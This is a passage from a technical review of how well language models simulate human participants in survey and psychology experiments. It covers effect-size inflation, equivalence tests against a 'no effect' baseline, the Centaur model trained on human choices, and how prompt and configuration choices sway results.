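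Experiments use different scales, so researchers usually divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers. If a message raises average support for a tax from 5.0 to 5.5 and the answers have an SD of 2, the effect is 0.25 SD. A simulated effect can match the human one in direction, statistical significance or size, and researchers differ on which of these they count as success.

### The first demonstrations

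Horton and colleagues began with a 1986 survey about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82 percent of respondents called this unfair or very unfair. In the current version of their paper, they varied the new price from $16 to $100 and gave GPT-4 political personas ranging from socialist to libertarian. The simulated respondents generally rated larger increases as less fair, and those with left-wing personas always rated the increase to $20 as unfair. The pattern held when they translated the question into ten languages or replaced the shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday.

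Other results depended on the model. When Horton and colleagues asked models how to divide a budget between road safety and car safety, some strongly favoured whichever division the prompt presented as the status quo, as people do, while others barely did. All three researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) repeated four classic studies with simulated participants identified only by a title and surname, such as Ms. Huang. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. With the largest model in this test, simulated players almost always accepted offers of at least half and rarely accepted $1 or less, much as people do. With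 smaller models, they accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate.

Another experiment repeated with simulated participants was Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, in which an experimenter told people to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a victim, who was really an actor. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 simulated ones. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size in samples this small.

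The fourth study did not replicate. When many people estimate a quantity, their errors tend to cancel out. In a case from 1907, the median of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was 9 pounds off, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. With the newest models, most of Aher and colleagues' simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to questions such as the melting point of aluminium, so there were few errors to cancel out. The researchers called this the hyper-accuracy distortion and suspected that it came from training models to be truthful. In a later example, nearly all the digital twins knew how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

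### Counting the effects that reappear

Researchers then began to repeat large numbers of published experiments. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) covers 133 findings from media research. The simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. A main effect is the average difference a treatment makes. An interaction occurs when that difference depends on another factor, as when a message persuades young people but not old people.

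Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. They chose experiments that used written scenarios because the human participants were also responding to invented situations. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the team sometimes changed the original materials by adding explanations or highlighting details that the models had missed.

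Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects and 46 to 63 percent of the interactions. They also produced significant effects in 68 to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. A significant simulated effect was therefore about as common when people had shown no significant effect as when they had, which made it very weak evidence that the effect existed in people. Cui and colleagues note that some of the original studies may have missed real effects because their data were noisy, but this could explain all of the extra simulated effects only if most of the original null results were such misses.

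The simulated effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones. Li's explanation is that repeated calls to one model vary less than answers from different people. Suppose a message raises average support by half a point among both real and simulated participants. If the SD is 2 for the human answers and 0.8 for the simulated ones, the standardised effects are 0.25 and 0.63, which makes the simulated effect two and a half times as large. Variance compression can therefore inflate a standardised effect even when the model predicts the change in the average exactly.

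Experiments on race, gender and ethics replicated much less often. The models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when instructed to ignore social norms, which Li attributes to safeguards added by their developers. This limits what researchers can learn about prejudice. For example, if a model never favours one job applicant over another because of race, researchers cannot use it to find out which hiring procedures reduce discrimination.

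Some published results are wrong, so simulated participants can also match a published result without matching people. Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, used Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated earlier psychology experiments. In the studies they selected, 52.9 percent of the original findings replicated. Simulated participants with personas, which included personality traits, agreed with the new human results on 37.5 percent of the studies, compared with 7.7 percent without personas. With personas, agreement was 55.6 percent where the original finding had replicated and 14.3 percent where it had not. These are pilot results from only about 16 studies, judging by the percentages, but they suggest the same weakness with null effects that Cui and colleagues found.

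Larger models usually reproduce more effects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business operations. A version of the model Qwen with 7 billion parameters reproduced three of them, and one with 72 billion reproduced seven. The paper attributes part of this success to the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training may therefore help a model match the direction of a human effect while making the spread of its answers less like the spread of human answers.

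### Predicting the size of effects

In July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a test in *Nature* that focused on effect sizes. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. The team used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample would respond to each version of the material, then predicted each effect by subtracting the average response to one version from the average response to another.

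The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation at roughly 0.85 in a 2024 draft of the study, compared with roughly 0.5 in Cui and colleagues' data. The predictions still correlated highly with the effects in studies that were not published or posted online until after GPT-4's training data ended, so recall of the results cannot explain the correlation. Prominent open models also predicted the effects well.

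GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants in the study. An earlier test had a similar result. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked models to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for those of GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5.

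GPT-4's predicted effects in the *Nature* study correlated highly with the real ones, but the economist Bickley notes in a commentary that the predictions were about twice as large. Correlation does not measure this kind of error. A model that exactly doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation, but it would predict 0.2 SD when the true effect was 0.1 SD. Its error of 0.1 SD would be the same as if it had predicted no effect at all.

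Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One possible reason is that treatments designed for the same purpose often have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank. For example, if a model's errors have an SD of 0.1 and are unrelated to the true effects, the correlation between its predictions and the true effects is 0.89 when the true effects have an SD of 0.2, but only 0.45 when they have an SD of 0.05.

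Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, with some differences in favour of white and Republican samples. This is compatible with Pew's finding that digital twins represented Republicans' opinions especially badly, because a model can misjudge a group's opinions and still predict how much a message will change them, like stand-in B in the earlier table.

### "No effect" as a baseline

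A high correlation can coexist with large errors, so researchers also need to test whether simulated and human effects are close in size. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable, because it may fail to find a difference simply because the samples are small. An equivalence test requires positive evidence of a match. The researcher first chooses a margin, δ, which is the largest difference that would be acceptable for the intended use. The simulation passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin:

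|simulated effect − human effect| + 1.645 × standard error of the difference < δ

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from one sample to another.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a prediction of "no effect" can pass this test without anyone running a model. The predicted effect is exactly zero and has no error of its own, so it passes whenever:

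|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error of the human effect < δ

Researchers can check this before the simulation begins. In one experiment that Shao and colleagues used, some of 4,003 Americans read that 79 percent of the public believes Americans should try to fight global warming. The message hardly changed participants' intentions to express support publicly. The effect was 0.007 SD, with a standard error of 0.028, so the calculation is:

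0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.053

With a margin of 0.10, a prediction of no effect would pass. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed with a predicted effect of 0.028 SD, but so did two open models that predicted effects of −0.017 and −0.019, opposite in sign to the human estimate. Passing was therefore not evidence that a model responded to the message as people do.

An imprecise human study causes the reverse problem, because even a perfect simulation cannot pass if 1.645 times the study's standard error is larger than the margin. With two equal groups, a margin of 0.20 SD requires about 136 people in each group, and a margin of 0.10 SD requires about 540.

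Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* archive. They used a margin of 0.20 SD and the 156 effects that the original researchers had hypothesised, for which the correlation was 0.81. For comparison, they calculated how often a model would pass if its answers ignored the treatment but were as noisy as GPT-4's.

| Number of passes | 72 effects where "no effect" passes | 84 effects where "no effect" fails | All 156 effects |
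|---|---|---|---|
| "No effect" | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Unresponsive model (expected) | 59.8 | 1.6 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4 | 42 | 16 | 58 |

GPT-4 passed on 58 effects, slightly fewer than expected from the unresponsive model, so its total is no evidence that it predicted anything. The evidence that it did comes from the 84 larger or less precisely measured effects on which a prediction of "no effect" fails. GPT-4 passed on 16 of these, compared with 1.58 expected by chance.

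Some overlap with a prediction of "no effect" is unavoidable when many real effects are small. Even if GPT-4 had reproduced every human effect, apart from its own noise, "no effect" would also have passed in about half of the cases where GPT-4 passed. The actual share was 72 percent. GPT-4 also failed on 30 of the 72 effects where "no effect" passes. Noise alone would account for about 12 of those failures, so in many of the rest, GPT-4 probably predicted a sizeable effect where people showed little or none.

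In 93 of the 156 cases, or 60 percent, the human effect was not statistically significant. Always predicting "not significant" would therefore match the human result 60 percent of the time, which is a useful baseline for judging replication rates. GPT-4 matched the human result in 91 or 110 cases (58 or 71 percent), depending on how the researchers calculated its uncertainty.

Much of GPT-4's error was in the scale of its predictions. Before correction, its average squared error was only 10 percent lower than that of predicting "no effect". Shao and colleagues then multiplied the predictions for each experiment by a factor estimated from the other experiments. This made the squared error 66 percent lower than that of "no effect" and raised the number of passes from 58 to 76. Of those 76, 22 were on effects where "no effect" fails. The correction required human results from similar experiments.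 The reanalysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose its margin after the data were available.

### The same model on different outcomes

In their own test, Shao and colleagues simulated the global warming experiment and a similar one with 3,361 people in 11 countries. They built each persona from a real participant's answers before the treatment and had it answer under both conditions. They registered four comparisons of intentions to speak about climate change before collecting the simulated answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed three of the four, while a prediction of no effect in every comparison passed all four.

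The researchers had also registered a test that a model would fail if it simply predicted no effect. They predicted that people who had most underestimated public support for climate action would raise their estimates most after reading the true figure. Both human and simulated participants showed this pattern, with similar strength. In the American experiment, the slope was −0.182 for people and −0.162 for the model.

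The American message changed people's beliefs about what others think and do by an average of 0.351 SD, but changed the simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065 SD, less than a fifth as much. The model had predicted which participants would change most but greatly underestimated the average change. All five models that answered these questions underestimated it, and one predicted a change in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made this error even though it recognised the experiment every time the researchers asked about it. The researchers singled out this result after seeing the data, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

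Their last test shows how hyper-accuracy can limit a treatment effect. Each member of a five-person group knew different facts about a decision, and the group had to share them to find the best option. Adding an AI facilitator led human groups to mention 2.9 more facts on average. Groups simulated with Claude Sonnet 5.5 already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without a facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.8, and they gained 1.0. In groups simulated with the open model Mistral, the facilitator reduced the number of facts mentioned by 1.8.

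Differences between models can be even larger. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) simulated an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, either alone or with a credibility label from an AI system. Among people, the label explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. The figure was 0.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 percent for Gemma, a smaller Google model, but 16.8 percent for a very small Llama model from Meta. All three models got the direction of the effect right, so they would have scored equally on direction alone.

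The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), the model GLM-5.3 scored 0.453 for reproducing human effects, and rewording the prompt produced scores from 0.220 to 0.593. Adding simulated participants or background information made no significant difference. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that one sentence of persona description could erase, weaken or reverse a classic psychological effect. It also found that some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, which suggests that the experiments were in the training data. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one that gives the expected result can therefore make a simulation look much more accurate than it is.

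### Planning human experiments with simulated ones

Ranking treatments is the best-supported use. If predictions and real effects follow bell curves, predictions that correlate with real effects at 0.81 put two randomly chosen effects in the right order about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent at a correlation of 0.5. But a health agency choosing among ten versions of a vaccination message faces a task more like a megastudy, where correlations were lower. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the agency would do well to collect human forecasts too. Rankings can also serve harmful purposes. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Even if a model refuses to write such posts, someone might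 still use it to choose among existing ones.

Simulated effect sizes are a poor guide to how many people a study needs. Horton and colleagues suggest using simulated data for this calculation, but the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so errors in the effect size are magnified. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 percent significance level, a study needs about 98 people per group if the effect is 0.4 SD, and about 392 if it is 0.2 SD. If a simulation doubled the true effect from 0.2 to 0.4 SD, a researcher who relied on it would recruit a quarter of the people needed and have only a 29 percent chance of detecting the effect. Simulations can also understate effects, so halving every simulated effect would not reliably correct the error. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, understated the change in beliefs about climate norms by a factor of five.

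Simulations are also unreliable for deciding that a treatment does nothing. In Cui and colleagues' data, the models gave a null result in only 17 to 32 percent of the cases where people had shown no effect. They also failed to reproduce 19 to 27 percent of the main effects that people had shown. A simulated result, whether null or significant, is therefore weak evidence about whether a treatment works.

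Simulated pilots can reveal flaws in a study even when the simulated answers are inaccurate. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, describe a system that gives a draft study to 50 personas and examines the reasoning the model generates before each answer. One draft question asked how often people had encountered online content made or modified with AI. A persona unfamiliar with AI answered "rarely" because it might not recognise such content, while one familiar with AI answered "often" because it would notice more. The answers therefore depended on how well people could spot AI content as well as how much of it they saw. The suggested revision asked about content that people believed AI had created.

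An ambiguous question needs rewriting no matter who points out the ambiguity, so this method can work even if the personas do not represent real groups accurately. Hazra and colleagues found that their system produced more new and higher-quality criticisms than human pilots did, at a similar or lower cost. Twelve experienced researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful. Some criticisms may concern misreadings that no real participant would make, so the researcher decides which criticisms justify a change.

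## Models trained on human choices

Researchers can fine-tune a language model on human responses, which changes the model itself, whereas a prompt changes only its input. They give the model a record of what a person saw, measure the probability it assigns to the response that person chose, and adjust its parameters to raise that probability. If 70 percent of people choose an option in a given situation, the model scores best by assigning that option a probability of 0.7, so this training works directly against variance compression.

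Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known model trained this way, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They first rewrote data from 160 psychology experiments as plain text, producing a dataset called Psych-101 that contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Some participants chose between slot machines with different payouts or between lotteries. Others picked the odd one out of three objects, or said whether a letter matched the one shown two steps earlier. Each transcript gives the instructions for one person's session, then lists what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they won or lost.

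The base model was Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The researchers froze these parameters and added low-rank adapters, which are small trainable components, with 0.15 percent as many parameters. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Only the participants' choices counted towards the training score, so the model learned to predict those choices and not the wording of the instructions.

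### Scoring a prediction

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. If a person can play machine B or machine C and plays C, p is the probability the model gave to C.

| Probability the model gave to C | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
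| 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |

If the person plays C in 80 percent of rounds, in no predictable order, a model does best by giving C a probability of 0.8 every time. Its average score is then 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50. A model that always gave C a probability of 0.99 would average 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always giving C a probability of 0.5.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the other 10 percent. Its average score was 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. A score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving every chosen option a probability of 0.64, and a score of 0.56 is equivalent to a probability of 0.57. A cognitive model is usually a small set of equations for one type of task, such as prospect theory for choices between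 gambles. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments compared.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists normally fit such a model to one person and test it on other choices by the same person, but here the models had to predict people they had not been fitted to.

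### Experiments outside the training data

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One changed the cover story of a task in the training data, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Another had three slot machines, while Psych-101 included tasks with two machines and with more than three. A third used logic problems based on a law school admission test, a subject they had deliberately left out of the training data.

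| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the number of options affects them. Centaur also performed well on six other types of task, including moral dilemmas and economic games. The researchers concluded that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), they went further in a 2024 draft, presenting Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition.

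Later tests support the claim that Centaur generalises, but not that it generalises to every experiment. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On the Psych-201 tasks that were new to Centaur, training on human choices improved predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

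Prompting had a much smaller effect. Adding a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details changed the predictions of ordinary language models by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Training models as assistants made their predictions worse, and in the Qwen family the loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

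*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, August 2026) reports on fourteen models, all smaller than Centaur, trained on Psych-101. On new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many. All fourteen also beat the best model without such training, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. On 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201, only three of the fourteen did, and larger models had a clear advantage. More participants in the same experiments would add little, since each doubling of the training data brought a smaller gain. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but did not test this.

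### Whether the model uses the task

People tend to repeat themselves, so a model can often predict a choice from earlier choices without taking the task into account. Someone who pressed J in 16 of the last 20 rounds will probably press J again, whatever J stands for. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reports that Centaur beat specialised models even without a description of the task. On other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models when it wasn't given the earlier choices.

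Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on altered transcripts of the four tasks on which it had done best. One version removed the instructions, another replaced them with an order to always answer J, and a third kept only the earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without instructions and with the false order, and on two of the four with choices alone. It scored significantly worse than with the original text, so it had been using some of the removed text. Liu and Ding nevertheless concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

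The false order is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the transcript showed a participant who was not pressing J every time, so a good predictor should expect that person to go on ignoring the order. Removing the instructions also left the description of each round, and a reader could work out much of the task from that. The condition with choices alone is stronger evidence, because nothing in it indicates what the choices were about. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the study does not refute the wider programme but does "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's developers did not respond to the magazine's questions.

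Oh and Gobet ran a broader version of the test on eight of their models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance remained after each change. With two options, random guessing scores 0.69, so a model that scored 0.49 on the full transcript and 0.59 on an altered one would keep half its advantage.

| What the model could read | Advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
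| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Earlier choices, with vague words in place of what people saw and won | −12% |
| Earlier choices only | −26% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than chance. Instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the models depended heavily on what participants saw and what feedback they received. Xie and Zhu's result held on the two sequential tasks they had examined but not on average across the 27 experiments. Some of the loss may have occurred because the altered transcripts looked unlike anything in the training data. Oh and Gobet also did not run these tests on Centaur itself. Still, habit alone probably does not explain most of what models learn from Psych-101, even if it accounts for much of their success on some tasks.

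### When the model makes its own choices

In all these tests, the model predicted one choice at a time and was given the person's actual choice before predicting the next. To replace a participant, it has to generate the whole sequence, with its own earlier choices in the transcript it reads. Suppose a person plays machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays machine 2 for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule generated the choices itself, starting with machine 1, it would choose machine 1 in all 100 rounds.

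Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task like this, in which the initially better machine paid out 80 percent of the time for 50 rounds and 20 percent after that. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept playing that machine to the end. Llama without Centaur's training on human choices predicted individual choices less well but switched more realistically. The study compared the models with a standard learning equation, not human data, although people are known to switch after several rounds.

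The other two comparisons used human data. In the horizon task, people choose between two machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. With six, they more often try the machine that looks worse, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not reproduce this difference, even though the task was in its training data. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people when the sorting rule changed without warning, and it more often abandoned a rule that was still correct.

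In their own simulations of the horizon task, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned a similar average score (54.1 points versus 52.8). Both findings can be true, because a model can match people's overall level of exploration without exploring more when it has more choices left. The horizon task was designed to measure that increase, so a researcher using Centaur to pilot a new version could get realistic scores and still miss the effect under study.

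One likely cause is that Centaur was trained only on real people's histories. When it makes an odd choice, the resulting history is one that was rare or absent in training, so its next choice is less reliable too. The University of Bristol article *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes other tests, in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition.

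Binz has since accepted part of the criticism. In a 2026 grant proposal to the European Research Council, *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, he writes that good predictions do not guarantee human-like behaviour when a model generates its own choices. He plans a benchmark to test whether such models reproduce a broad set of established psychological effects. He still promises models that work for any experiment expressible in natural language.

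### Training on social science experiments

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to studies of attitudes and persuasion. Its dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, which earlier researchers had run on nationally representative samples. The model takes as input a participant's demographic details, the material they saw and a question, and predicts their answer. Unlike Centaur, it does not receive the participant's earlier answers, so it cannot use their habits to make the prediction.

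Kolluri and colleagues compared predicted and real answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half of the people answer 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 and half answer 1, while the model answers 0.5 for everyone. The averages match, but every answer would have to move by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. In this data, spreading guesses evenly over the scale gives a distance of about 0.2, and the lowest attainable distance is about 0.1 because of random variation in the human samples.

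On studies absent from the fine-tuning data, the best fine-tuned model's predictions were 26 percent closer to human responses than those of its base model, Qwen2.5-14B, and 13 percent closer than GPT-4o's. The improvement was 71 percent when the model had trained on some conditions of an experiment and predicted the others. A researcher who has already tested several messages on people may therefore get better predictions for one more message than for a new study.

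A shorter distance does not ensure a correct treatment effect. If a base model's distance were 0.20, a 26 percent improvement would still leave it at about 0.15. Errors that large could hide or reverse a difference of 0.03 between two experimental conditions unless they cancelled out. Training on people's answers reproduced the distributions best, but training the model to prefer one person's answer over another's predicted individual answers most accurately.

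Other researchers fine-tune models on the share of a group that chose each option instead of on individual answers, which suits opinion polling. Kolluri and colleagues describe one such dataset, by Suh and colleagues, with 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 distributions of answers. The two projects used different questions and groups, so their percentage improvements are not comparable.

### Using predictions to find explanations

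Centaur's success at prediction does not show how people choose because, as explained earlier, matching people's output does not establish that a model works the way they do. Training Llama on human choices to produce Centaur made its internal activity better at predicting brain scans, but for people reading sentences the correlation rose by only about 0.007. Binz's proposal describes Centaur as a black box that is "not explanatory in itself". Oh and Gobet suggest using models of this kind to estimate the noise ceiling. If such a model predicts choices that a theory cannot, those choices follow a pattern that the theory does not capture.

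Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain people's choices in an experiment where they picked between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The model's explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as equations, this rule scored 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better.

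The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted but the rule had not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. A revised rule that weighed both considerations scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a psychologist can read it and test it on new participants. This method depends on Centaur using the ratings. Where Centaur instead predicts from people's tendency to repeat key presses, that tendency may explain the gap between Centaur and a theory, and a theory of how people weigh expert advice does not need to account for it.

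In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro designed experiments, Centaur simulated 25 participants for each, and the agents built theories from the simulated choices. The researchers then tested these theories on ten human experiments that the agents had not used, and found that theories built from simulated data can also apply to people.

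## Tests that control for memory and analysts' choices

A simulated respondent can match human data because the model predicts people well, because its training data included the results, or because a researcher tried many settings and reported the one that fit best.

### How much the settings matter

To simulate a survey, a researcher has to choose a model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in each prompt, and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. Cummins (2025) varied all four in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, and used each of the 252 resulting configurations to simulate how 85 real people would answer two questionnaires. One questionnaire measured the belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards Black and White Americans.

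Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people. In the simulated data, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across configurations. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 came closest, with 0.24, but the correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. No configuration ranked individuals well, since the highest correlation between people's real and simulated scores was 0.36.

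The amount of personal detail had the most consistent effect, influencing four of the five measures of fit. Using a reasoning model affected only how well the distributions of answers matched, and asking questions together or separately had no reliable effect on any measure. More detail helped the models rank individuals, but the seven configurations that most reliably recovered the correlation between the questionnaires used little or no detail. No single configuration was therefore best for every purpose.

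Eighty-five people are too few to identify the best configuration. When Cummins repeatedly split them into halves, the correlation in one half typically differed from the other half's by 0.24, about as much as the simulated correlations did (0.26), so some configurations will match by luck. The differences between configurations are harder to attribute to chance, because all of them simulated the same people, and the range was just as wide at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's answers.

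Cummins then repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' work, which tested whether GPT-3 reproduced the relationships among 11 traits and attitudes in the 2016 American National Election Study. The relationships in their simulated data correlated at 0.72 with those in the human data. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents. Thirteen could not be scored, partly because some models refused to guess a person's race, age or gender. The correlations for the other 53 ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The best configuration, GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5, had been among the weaker ones at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires.

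Reporting the score of the best of many configurations exaggerates that configuration's accuracy, even when the researcher reports the score honestly. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true accuracy of 0.60, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 0.69. Testing every configuration on the same people makes the errors less independent, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), for example, researchers chose the best of six prompts and reported its accuracy using the same 340 people, which exaggerates the models' accuracy.

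The remedy is to choose the configuration on one group of people and test it on another. When Cummins did this with the two questionnaires, the chosen configuration gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first group, close to the human figure of 0.165. In the second group, it gave −0.02, compared with a human figure of 0.357. With the larger election sample, the chosen configuration's score fell only from 0.88 in the first group to 0.80 in the second.

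Settings may change the size of a result more than its direction. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), Crainic, Yee and Koh used six models and 2,592 combinations of settings to simulate answers to three questions from the 2024 election study. Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95 percent of cases on two questions and 83 percent on the third. But on the well-posed questions, the simulated gaps between the parties were 1.7 to 2.2 times the real ones. The wording of the question mattered most on gun control, and the choice of model on the other two.

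### Answer order and labels

Early language models also responded to the order and labels of answer options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave models questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, and shuffled the options. A model that responded only to content would then choose option A no more often than any other, but the models systematically favored particular labels or positions.

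If a model picks option A 70 percent of the time whatever A stands for, it will appear to be 70 percent in favour of a policy when "yes" comes first and 30 percent in favour when "no" does. Averaging over both orders gives 50 percent, which is correct because the model has expressed no preference. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all possible orders, models trained only to continue text spread their answers almost evenly over the options.

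The order of answer options influences people too, but not in the same way. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that changing the order shifted different versions of Llama 2 in opposite directions. In newer models, Crainic and colleagues found large effects of wording, while Cummins, whose tests included GPT-5 mini, found no reliable effect of asking questions together or separately. Neither study varied the order of the options, so researchers using a current model should still shuffle them and average the results.

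### Registering and reporting choices

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, so that readers can check whether the plan later changed to suit the results. Cummins recommends preregistering the simulation's purpose, the human data it will be compared with and the criteria for success, then reporting the results of all plausible configurations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides a template and encourages independent teams to repeat each test on other models.

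Preregistering a simulation offers less protection than preregistering a human study, because a researcher can easily run the simulation, look at the result and register the plan afterwards. Registering the simulated answers before any human answers exist is a stronger safeguard. Trying many configurations then gives no advantage, because the researcher cannot yet see which one fits the human answers.

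Readers also need to know what researchers did. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published a 14-item checklist, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2026). They asked 68 experts to rate 29 candidate items, revised the list, and had 80 experts vote on the 22 that remained. An item needed more than two thirds of the votes to be included. All 80 wanted researchers to report the exact model version, and 79 wanted the exact prompt.

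Only 56 percent voted to include the risk of training leakage, 49 percent a comparison with other models or methods, and 36 percent the reasons for the prompt's design. These items are now optional, so a researcher can complete all 14 required items without disclosing how many other prompts they tried or whether the answers might have been in the model's training data. Some experts said informally that they had voted against useful items because the checklist also covers uses such as labelling text, and the items did not apply to every kind of study.

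### Ruling out memory

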